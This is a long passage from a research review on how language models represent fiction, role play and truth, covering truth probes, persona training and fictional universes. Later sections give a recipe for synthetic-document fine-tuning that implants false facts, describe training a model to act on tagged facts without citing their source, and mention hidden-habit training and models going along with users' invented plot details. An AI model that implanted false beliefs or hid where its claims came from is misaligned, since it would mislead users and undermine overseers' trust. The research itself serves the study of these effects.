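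The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed in the same way, though somewhat less, while the 4-billion-parameter one barely changed on the topic questions. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing the activations in one direction made the model answer "Yes" more often to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "No" more often. An investigator therefore can't assume that a direction found without the story means the same thing inside it.

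### Playing Darwin

Historical figures are useful for testing role play because historians know many of their false beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 false statements on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Because both sets are false, any difference in how a model treats them must come from something other than their truth.

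The truth probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements on ordinary subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues put its scores on a common scale:

$$\text{calibrated score}=\frac{s-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score for a statement, and the barred terms are the average scores for false and true statements. A typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1.

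They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the personas in several ways. The lightest was to describe the character in the prompt. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. *Open Character Training* went further, training the model first on responses that followed a written account of the character's outlook, then on the character's descriptions of itself.

To test the model's commitment to a belief from the period, the researchers supplied that belief as its first reply, then told it that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure. In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the belief.

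| Training and model | Movement towards "true" | Defended the belief | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning, Llama | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Persona fine-tuning, Qwen | +0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Open Character Training, Llama | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Open Character Training, Qwen | +0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

After persona fine-tuning, Llama identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its answers to questions about who it was, according to a judge model. Yet the fine-tuning hardly shifted the model's beliefs toward those of the character's period, and the model usually gave up false period beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It held much more firmly to period beliefs that are true, defending them 64.9% of the time. For example, the model fine-tuned as Darwin would give up the aether but defend claims that modern science still accepts.

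Open Character Training had a stronger effect. Llama defended most of the period beliefs and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. But Sturgeon and colleagues evaluated these models with the character's description in the prompt, so the results don't show whether training overwrote the modern facts in the weights. To find out, they would have to ask the models about the same facts without the description.

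The +0.124 figure isn't directly comparable with the +0.05 for persona fine-tuning, because it measures how much further the period beliefs moved than the matched false statements did, while the +0.05 measures the movement of the period beliefs alone. The +0.124 also comes from layer 30. The researchers had trained their original probe on plain text, and when they tested it on chat-formatted text, it worked well at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, Open Character Training showed a gap of +0.201 and persona fine-tuning showed none, so the two methods do seem to differ, although the exact sizes are uncertain.

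An insensitive probe could also have produced the small numbers. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the probe on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, its scores for false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28, so the probe can register larger shifts.

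### What a truth probe might be measuring

True sentences tend to be more plausible than false ones and usually fit better with the text around them, so a probe trained on both may have learned to detect truth, plausibility, or fit with the context. When the prompt describes Darwin, a claim about the aether fits the context better than a false claim that Darwin would have rejected. The aether claim's score could therefore rise without any change in what the model treats as true. Matching the two sets of claims by topic doesn't solve the problem, because they would still differ in how well they fit the persona.

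Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, and they ran several controls. One used prompts with 32 biographical questions and answers in the persona's voice. On Llama, these raised period beliefs relative to the matched statements by 0.88 on the probe's raw scale. Facts from other personas' lives raised them by 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia-style facts by about 0.35. Much of the effect on Llama therefore didn't depend on the particular character. On Qwen, by contrast, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

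They also trained a second probe to tell the period beliefs from the matched statements. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. When they removed this second direction from the activations of the models with Open Character Training, 61% of the gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. So the truth probe was detecting more than what the character would say. It could still have been detecting how well a statement fitted the context, because a direction for coherence might also be perpendicular to the one they removed.

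The behavioural tests offer more independent support. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended about 27% of statements whose probe scores were one standard deviation above average, compared with about 7% of those one standard deviation below. The correlation between a statement's score and whether Llama defended it was weak, at 0.21. It fell only to 0.15 when the researchers used the change in each statement's score instead, which largely removes differences in the statements' initial plausibility.

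The size of the results depended heavily on the choice of probe. For Llama with Open Character Training, a probe retrained on the new model gave the gap of +0.201 at layer 56. The original probe gave only +0.04, and the original direction with a recalibrated scale gave +0.39. All three gaps are positive, but they differ too much to establish how far the character's beliefs moved.

The objection is weaker against the persona fine-tuning result. If the probe had been responding to coherence, playing Darwin should have raised the scores of Darwin's beliefs, so coherence can't easily explain why they rose so little. The finding that light role play leaves the model's representation of truth mostly intact is therefore better supported than the finding that deeper training changes it.

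### Applying the truth probe to fiction

Sturgeon and colleagues also prepared ten fictional characters, including Gandalf, C-3PO and Sherlock Holmes, with statements that are true in the characters' own worlds, such as that the Force binds the galaxy together. But they report results for these characters only in averages with all the other personas, as part of a check on whether fine-tuning had changed the probe. The two stories about the sun and the conscious model are therefore the only direct evidence here on how fiction affects a truth probe.

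An investigator could test this by giving the model a story that moves the Eiffel Tower to Cairo, then scoring three statements that place the tower in Paris, in Cairo and, as a baseline, in Madrid. If the score for Cairo rises while the score for Paris stays well above Madrid's, the story has added a fact without removing the real one. If the score for Paris falls to Madrid's level, the story may have overwritten the real fact, and the investigator should then ask the model where the real tower stands.

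To check whether the probe responds only to coherence, the investigator could write a second version in which the tower stays in Rome, its first location in the story, but a liar claims it is in Cairo. The text would link the tower with Cairo just as often, but the claim would be false in the story as well as in reality. A third version could drop the narrator and have the model play a guide who works at the tower in Cairo. Judging by the conversations about consciousness and chakras, playing the guide should move the scores further than reading the story.

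## Testing knowledge of established fictional universes

A prompt that moves the Eiffel Tower to Cairo gives a model new information, but the model already learned in training that Harry Potter goes to school at Hogwarts. It learned this the same way it learned that the tower is in Paris, by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. Because both facts are in its weights, an investigator can't tell the fictional one from the real one by checking whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights. The investigator instead has to find out what, if anything, marks Hogwarts as fictional.

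Gander and colleagues' ideas about human memory suggest three ways a model might identify Hogwarts as fictional. It might link Hogwarts to the books it comes from, associate it directly with fiction, or infer from the content that a school of magic can't be real.

### Where fiction sits relative to truth

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of statement that they count as neither true nor false. The first kind comes from well-known fiction (for example, that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean). A program made up the second kind (for example, that Norminsk is in Jamoates), so models are very unlikely to have encountered these names in their training data. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

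The researchers recorded activations from 16 open models in the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each model, they trained a truth probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled all the fictional statements as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. They did the same with the made-up statements, and with random noise as a control. The table shows how many real, true statements crossed the probe's boundary after each retraining.

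| Also labelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Made-up statements | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Random noise | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Including known fiction barely moved the probe's boundary between true and false statements for cities and medicines, apparently because fiction's activations form a separate cluster far from the others. On a measure of the distance between two sets of activations, cities from known fiction were 2.28 from true statements, compared with 0.58 for made-up cities and 0.40 for false statements about real cities.

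The comparison isn't quite even, because there were 1,752 made-up statements about cities and only 700 fictional ones, so relabelling the made-up ones changed more of the training data. For medicines, the numbers were closer, at 1,000 and 804, but the effects of relabelling still differed about ninefold. Spelling doesn't explain the result either. Fictional names have unusual letter patterns, but these were least noticeable for cities, where fiction was furthest from truth. The 40.6% figure for words may not be typical, because in an expanded analysis of 21 models, Dies and colleagues found that the probe almost always reclassified fewer than 10% of the true statements as not true.

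This is good evidence that models represent familiar fiction differently from both truth and falsehood, but the cluster may contain statements about anything often mentioned in novels and on fan sites, whether or not it is fictional. An investigator could check whether statements about Baker Street fall in the cluster, since it is a real street that most people know from fiction.

The study also leaves open whether models represent what is true within a story. In one version, the researchers relabelled only the correct fictional statements, so that Smallville being in Kansas counted as true and Smallville being in Virginia did not. Few true statements about the real world changed classification, but this doesn't show whether the probe could distinguish the two Smallville statements. A simpler way to test whether a model can distinguish real things from fictional ones is to ask it directly,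 as Sutradhar and Roger do with pairs such as the Death Star and the International Space Station.

### Why an impossible event isn't the same as a fictional one

A model might recognise fiction by its content, because many stories contain things that can't happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that separate four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because the sentence makes no sense in any world.

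To find the direction between two kinds, they took pairs of sentences that differed in little else and averaged the differences between their activations at the final full stop:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two sentences in pair $i$. In a new pair, the sentence whose activation has the larger product with $\bar v$ should be of the first kind. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as comparing the sentences' probabilities, and often much better. It also worked on pairs designed to be confusing, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

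Models separated the inconceivable events from the rest first, both in training and in their early layers. The line between improbable and impossible came last. Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
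|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions therefore capture something about what can happen in the real world. But they are of little use for identifying fiction, because most fictional events are possible. Sherlock Holmes, for example, rents rooms in Baker Street and plays the violin, which a real person could do. An impossible sentence also isn't necessarily fiction. "Someone cleaned a cloud" and most false claims about physics don't come from any story.

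Using the impossible direction to detect fiction would flag Harry Potter's flying broomstick but miss his glasses, because glasses are ordinary objects. A proper test would vary separately whether an event is fictional and whether it is possible. It would compare ordinary events from novels with ordinary events from history, and magical events from novels with impossible events that come from no story. A direction for fiction should distinguish the fictional events from the others in both comparisons.

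### When a user gets the plot wrong

In an early study, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested whether models had a stable enough picture of the world to alter it for a story. They gave nine models 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories and fiction, and asked in several ways whether each was true. Only Zephyr-7B and GPT-4 Turbo were reasonably consistent. Four models then wrote stories in which a given statement was true. When the statement was that unicorns exist, every model began with a world without unicorns and had someone discover one.

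These models are long out of date, and the test was flawed for fiction because it expected the same answer to "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" A model that answered yes to the first and no to the second about Harry being a wizard would have counted as inconsistent, even though those answers correctly distinguish fiction from reality.

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested knowledge of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels with a method they call HAUNT. First, the model writes two true statements and two lies about each work. Next, it judges the same statements without seeing which it had meant as lies. Finally, a user names the lies as two favourite scenes. The results for films were:

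| Model | Judged its own statements correctly | Went along with its own lies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

The method has no independent record of what happens in each film, so, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge, a model that changes its answer might be correcting an earlier mistake. Such corrections can't explain most of the failures, because DeepSeek misjudged only about 8% of its own statements but then accepted almost two-thirds of the lies. It still had the right information about the plot when it agreed with the user. Gemini even praised the invented scenes.

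A model can also do well on such a test by denying everything. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 12 models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film. After a second prompt, the models had confirmed such a scene in 53% of films on average, though only about 12% contain one. Claude Opus 4 confirmed one in 9% of films, so it must have missed some real references. Investigators should therefore mix true scenes with false ones and ask neutral questions before leading ones. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

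### Answers that come from a memorised script

Language models are trained on many famous works, so they may answer questions about a passage by drawing on memorized details of the original. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) tested this with six existing sets of questions about characters in television shows, films and novels. They replaced the characters' names, so that Sheldon and Amy from *The Big Bang Theory* might become Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

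GPT-4o identified the work behind 98% of the original passages, but only 40% after the names were replaced with ones from another culture. The new names lowered its score from 78.2 to 32.0 on identifying speakers in a television script, but only from 56 to 52 on questions about personality. Three graduate students did about as well on the questions with the new names as with the originals, which suggests that the passages still contained the information a reader needed.

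Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models had relied on word-for-word recall. But the new names also cut the models off from legitimate knowledge of the characters, which may explain some of the loss. A fan can recognise Sheldon from the way he talks without having memorised any dialogue. The researchers supplied short character descriptions, but these made little difference.

They also told the models to identify the speakers from relationships, events and personality, without retrieving who had said each line. With the original names, this instruction lowered accuracy by about 10%. With the new names, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only another 0.5 points, as one would expect if the instruction limits recall and the new names had already left little of it. The other two models lost 3 to 4 points, so the instruction may also have made the task itself harder.

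### Characters who know too much

A fictional universe also changes as its story goes on. Harry Potter marries Ginny Weasley, but a model playing him in his fifth year at Hogwarts shouldn't mention the marriage. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has 10,895 test items that place 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* at particular moments in their stories.

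Some questions concern events that haven't happened yet at the character's point in the story. Others depend on whether the character saw an event. For example, Ron should remember Harry receiving the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas, but Hermione, who was away, should not. A third group contains false premises, such as a question that asks first-year Harry how he "became Slytherin". GPT-4o and other models of the time often failed. Splitting the task into separate questions about when an event happened and who was there reduced the errors.

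These items test mainly what a character knows. *ArcANE* (2026) extends the approach to how a character behaves at different points in the plot.

A newer test, *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), measures separately whether a model recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it keeps to them. Models played 40 real and fictional characters. A model playing Shakespeare, for example, should say that he doesn't know Beth Harmon, the chess player from *The Queen's Gambit*. When asked separately who taught her chess, it should choose "I cannot answer that question". The table shows how often models got the first question right and the second wrong.

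| Model | Modern things, such as smartphones | People and characters from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |

Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people and characters are harder to suppress. The wording of the questions may matter just as much. Their smartphone example addresses Shakespeare directly, asking what "you" do when the battery dies. The Beth Harmon example reads like a quiz question, and a model could easily answer it as one. The figures for people and characters also mix differences in era with differences between fiction and reality, because the questions pair historical characters with modern ones, some of whom are real. Shakespeare can't know Beth Harmon both because she is fictional and because her story is set centuries after his death.

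*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most recent results, from tests in which the prompt contains a secret the model's character shouldn't know. For example, a character who knows no Spanish might overhear someone say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. Each scene has a twin with a different secret, and the score subtracts mentions of the twin's secret to allow for guessing. Eleven open models used secrets their characters couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above this baseline, and secrets their characters couldn't hear at 72 points above it. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point.

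Good behaviour could still depend on the format of the scene description. Changing only that format took Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points. The reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could perceive. This isn't possible for *Harry Potter*, because the later books can't be withheld from a model that has already learned them.

### A fan story with three possible answers

A fan story can create a three-way conflict between the prompt, the published books and reality. Nicolas Flamel is a convenient subject because he was a real Parisian scribe, who died in 1418 at about 80. In J. K. Rowling's first Harry Potter book, he has lived past 660 with the help of the Philosopher's Stone. An investigator could write a story set in Harry's world in which a thief steals the Stone and Flamel dies at 300.

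| Question | Right answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| In this story, how old is Flamel when he dies? | 300 | The prompt |
| In the published books, what age does he live past? | 660 | The books |
| In reality, how old did he live to be? | About 80 | Reality |
| In this story, which Hogwarts house is Harry in? | Gryffindor | The books, carried into the story |
| In this story, which river runs through London? | The Thames | Reality, carried into the story |
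| In this story, is Flamel alive when Harry starts school? | No | The prompt combined with the books |

Each wrong answer points to a different confusion. If the model answers "660" to the first question, it has relied on its memory of the books instead of the prompt. If it answers "300" to the second, it has applied the fan story's number to the books. If it answers "660" to the third, it has taken fiction for fact, possibly without any influence from the fan story. As with the tower, the investigator should therefore first check that the model answers the second and third questions correctly without the story.

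The question "How old was Flamel when he died?" has no single right answer unless it specifies a source, so without that label it shows only which source the model uses by default. Each question should have its own conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Questions should also be asked from outside the fiction, since *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* found larger shifts in representations after role play than after plain stories. The fan story should be new, because published fan fiction may be in the training data, which would add a fourth source.

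The case would also extend the work of Minder and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that switches it between answering from the text and answering from memory. Here memory holds two answers, 660 and about 80, and pushing the model towards memory wouldn't specify which one to use. If the push always produced the same answer regardless of the question, the model would need another signal to choose between the books and reality.

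### Telling one universe from another

None of these studies locates the facts of one fictional universe separately from those of another inside a model. Dies and colleagues put Gotham City, Bikini Bottom and Smallville in a single category. Han and colleagues tested across universes, but they examined only answers. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) looks for knowledge of the series in models trained to forget it, not at how models normally keep that knowledge separate. A model might have a separate marker for each universe, or one general marker for fiction and a loose association between Hogwarts and everything else in the books.

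A probe trained to name the universe could succeed by detecting the word "Hogwarts", so a better test would use words that several universes share. Elves are small household servants in *Harry Potter* but tall and immortal in *The Lord of the Rings*. An investigator could ask what elves look like in each, then copy activations from one question into the other at a position between the title and the word "elves". If the description changed to fit the other universe, the copied activations would have carried a marker for it. The investigator could then try the same patch on other shared words, such as "wizard" and "troll". If it worked only for elves, the activations had probably carried a fact about elves rather than a marker for the universe.

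## Testing what training on invented facts does to real knowledge

A finished model has already learned about Hogwarts, so researchers can't check what it knew about real schools beforehand. Instead, they invent new facts, train the model on them and compare the result with the original. Training also poses a greater risk to real knowledge than the earlier tests did, because it changes the model's weights, whereas a story in the prompt doesn't.

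### Documents from a world where the fact is true

The usual method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a model trains on documents written as if a false fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this recipe on Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Describe a world where the false fact is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model plan many kinds of document from that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise them.
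3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the next token throughout, as in its original training.

For a document with tokens $x_1,x_2,\dots$, training reduces the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which falls as the model gets better at predicting the text. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true.

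*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. The total is 20 million tokens, or roughly 150 novels' worth of text repeating the same invented fact. Slocum and colleagues found that the model brought up the false fact in answer to unrelated questions when it was trained without the web pages and without a short tag at the top of each document.

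### How firmly the model holds the false fact

Slocum and colleagues tested for three signs of belief: whether the model uses the fact in its reasoning, whether it defends the fact when challenged, and whether it represents the fact internally as it does facts it knows. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. For comparison, they gave the original model the same facts in a prompt, using the most effective of 20 written to be convincing. They also tried editing the weights directly.

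One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. To see whether the models used it, the researchers asked them for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. The false temperature affected the answers of the prompted and document-trained models, but mostly not those of the directly edited models.

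The other two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the document-trained models usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Making a document-trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer before answering had almost no effect.

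For the third test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for any single direction in its activations that separated false statements from true ones across all topics. Success on all the tests depended on how plausible the false fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Could a probe tell it from a true fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
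| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | In two cases out of five |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Yes |

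The first row is little help in studying overwriting, because the model knew no real fact that the training could overwrite. The last row is the most relevant to the Eiffel Tower. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The training had therefore not erased what it knew about gravity. A model trained on documents that put the tower in Rome might likewise answer "Rome" to a plain question but still answer "Paris" when asked to check for errors.

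A standard truth probe seemed to show much more damage. Except for the least plausible facts, it usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. But it did the same for the prompted models, whose weights hadn't changed and which often abandoned the false fact when questioned. The probe may have been detecting the answer the situation called for, as Lampinen and colleagues' first probe did on "opposite day". So a truth probe marking Paris as false after training is weak evidence that the model has lost the real fact.

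The direction that separated implanted facts from true ones is also hard to interpret. Part of it responded to hypothetical scenarios, which might mean that the model represents an implanted fact somewhat like a supposition. Another part responded to how ordinary a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, so the probe could have picked up their style.

### Documents that say they are false

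Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document to test whether it would stop a model from learning the false claims inside. The shortest version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer one listed the false parts, and another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

The warnings reduced belief in the facts that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on the rest. When asked directly, the model could easily identify such a document as untrustworthy, but it didn't apply that judgement while learning from it.

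One kind of label did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations with an instruction that contained the false facts, a statement that they were false and a request to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model didn't treat the facts as true. The same approach was less reliable with documents. It stopped the model from treating the least plausible facts as true, but only reduced this effect for the others.

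Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary, truthful behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the instruction already contained the facts, so the model could predict the replies without learning anything new. This can't be the whole explanation, because models still learned from the documents with longer warnings, which also summarised the false facts.

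Adding one of these labels to a news article or textbook chapter doesn't turn it into fiction. To compare warnings with fiction, an investigator could train three copies of a model on texts that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. One copy would get news reports, another the same reports with a warning, and the third chapters from novels. All three sets should mention Rome equally often. The investigator would then ask each copy where the tower is, with no story in the prompt. If the copy trained on novels still answered "Paris" while the other two answered "Rome", the fictional form would have protected the real fact better than the warning did.

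### What remains of the true fact

A model can assert a false fact consistently and still represent the true one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, measured how much of the true fact survived in Qwen3.6-27B after training on false versions of 12 recent events. They scored true and false statements with a truth probe and calculated

$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

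where each $\bar s$ is an average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for unrelated text. Above zero, the true version still outranks the false one.

They wrote the training data for each event in two ways. For one set, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only the resulting text. Every model they trained on the first set asserted the false outcome in its answers, but how much knowledge of the true outcome remained varied from fact to fact. Training on the coherent world displaced the truth further and pushed the score below zero for most events.

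This is a reason to expect a richly described world to have a larger effect than a bare false statement. But the result doesn't cover novels, because the text presented the alternative world as real. The measurement also used a truth probe, which has the weaknesses already described.

The same study shows that different measures can disagree. When the researchers trained the model on wrong answers to maths problems, it also gave wrong answers to new problems. When it had to choose between the right answer and a wrong one, it still assigned the right one a higher probability. Yet a truth probe distinguished the two less well than before. A researcher using only one of these measures could conclude that the knowledge had survived or that it was fading, depending on the measure.

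Unexpectedly, the more strongly a model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The coherent world caused less misalignment than the bare instruction for 11 of the 12 events. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the inconsistency between what a model represents and what it asserts may cause the misalignment, but they show only a correlation across facts.

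Direct questions can also exaggerate how widely a model uses a false fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false facts, then had them play a game in which choosing a card depended on knowing a capital city. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, they chose the card matching the false fact only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true versions. The document-trained models in Slocum and colleagues' tests used their false facts much more widely, perhaps because their documents described so many consequences.

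### A model that believes what is in the tag

Document training needs a new run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. In training, they put a tag stating the false fact before each document. They then tested the model on tagged facts it had never seen. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning.

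The original model, Qwen3-8B, largely kept invented facts separate from its real knowledge. When it went along with a false fact in the tag, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. This resembles the link between a fact and its source that Gander and colleagues describe in human memory. Its belief rate on simple questions was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

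To find out whether the model still considered the facts false, Sutradhar and Roger used the *Jacobian lens*, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It refines the logit lens by first translating an activation from a middle layer into the form that the last layer uses. To do this, researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation would alter the last layer, both at that token and at later ones, and average this over many texts:

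$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual scoring step gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". When Claude plays another character, the lens shows "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of each turn, so the lens seems promising for studying fiction.

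Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong" just after the model had read the tag. These are averages over the middle layers, for their main model, which trained on 1,025 facts:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Words for falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | That same fact | 0.006 |
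| Trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained on tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

Training on tagged facts almost removed the sign that the original model registered the false fact as false, but the model kept its real knowledge. In tests to choose the training settings, the researchers picked a learning rate at which belief in the false fact rose only when the fact was in the tag. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level. The model had learned when to adopt a false fact without replacing the true one.

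The lens measures which words the model is inclined to output, so it can't fully settle how the model assesses the tagged fact. The training documents always presented the tagged fact as true, so the model may have learned not to output "false" after a tag without changing its assessment. The count of falsity words also fell without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 for false statements in a plain system prompt. Among the facts given to the main model, a lower count didn't predict which ones it would defend when a user pushed back.

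In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but the reward was nearly identical to their main measure of belief, and a model could earn it by learning not to mention the prompt. The falsity words had disappeared before this stage, so the reward can't explain their disappearance.

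The models were also small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or more new facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of them, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it mostly kept the label that the smaller model dropped. Ordinary document training showed no such weakness in larger models. Slocum and colleagues found that it worked best on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried.

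### "Real or fictional?"

Training on an invented fact could leave Paris intact and still damage something more general, the model's sense of what exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, designed a test for this. The researcher asks, for example, "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?", starts the answer with "It is" and compares the probabilities of the two possible endings. In the slightly simplified version that Sutradhar and Roger used, the score for an entity $e$ is

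$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}.$$

*Separation* is the average score for real entities minus the average for fictional or invented ones. It is 1 for a model that always tells them apart and 0 for one that can't. Nutter and colleagues call a loss of separation *reality drift*.

Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, and to names they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. After training on a single false fact, models gave real things an average score of 0.963 and invented things 0.343, so the separation was

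$$0.963-0.343=0.620.$$

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation | Separation for famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Trained on tagged facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

After training on invented facts, the models still recognised real things, but they became too willing to accept unfamiliar names as real. They did this even with orrenite, which had nothing to do with the facts they had learned. The training mostly didn't affect how they treated Hogwarts, presumably because they already knew so much about it.

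Training on invented facts can make a model more likely to treat even famous fiction as real. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to give it a hidden habit, such as promoting animal welfare. Those documents also treated invented companies and people as real. After training, the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%.

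The content of the documents may explain part of the difference. When Nutter and colleagues trained the same model on five false claims, the separation between real and made-up things fell from 87 points to 67, compared with 31 after training on the hidden habits. A tag at the start of each document also helped the models with hidden habits, cutting their average score for famous fiction from 52% to 26%, though it made them show the intended habit less.

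It isn't clear whether the gap between real and made-up things shrinks because real things look less real or because made-up things look more real. When Nutter and colleagues used a truth probe instead of the question, the change was mainly in the real things. In Qwen3-14B, the score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

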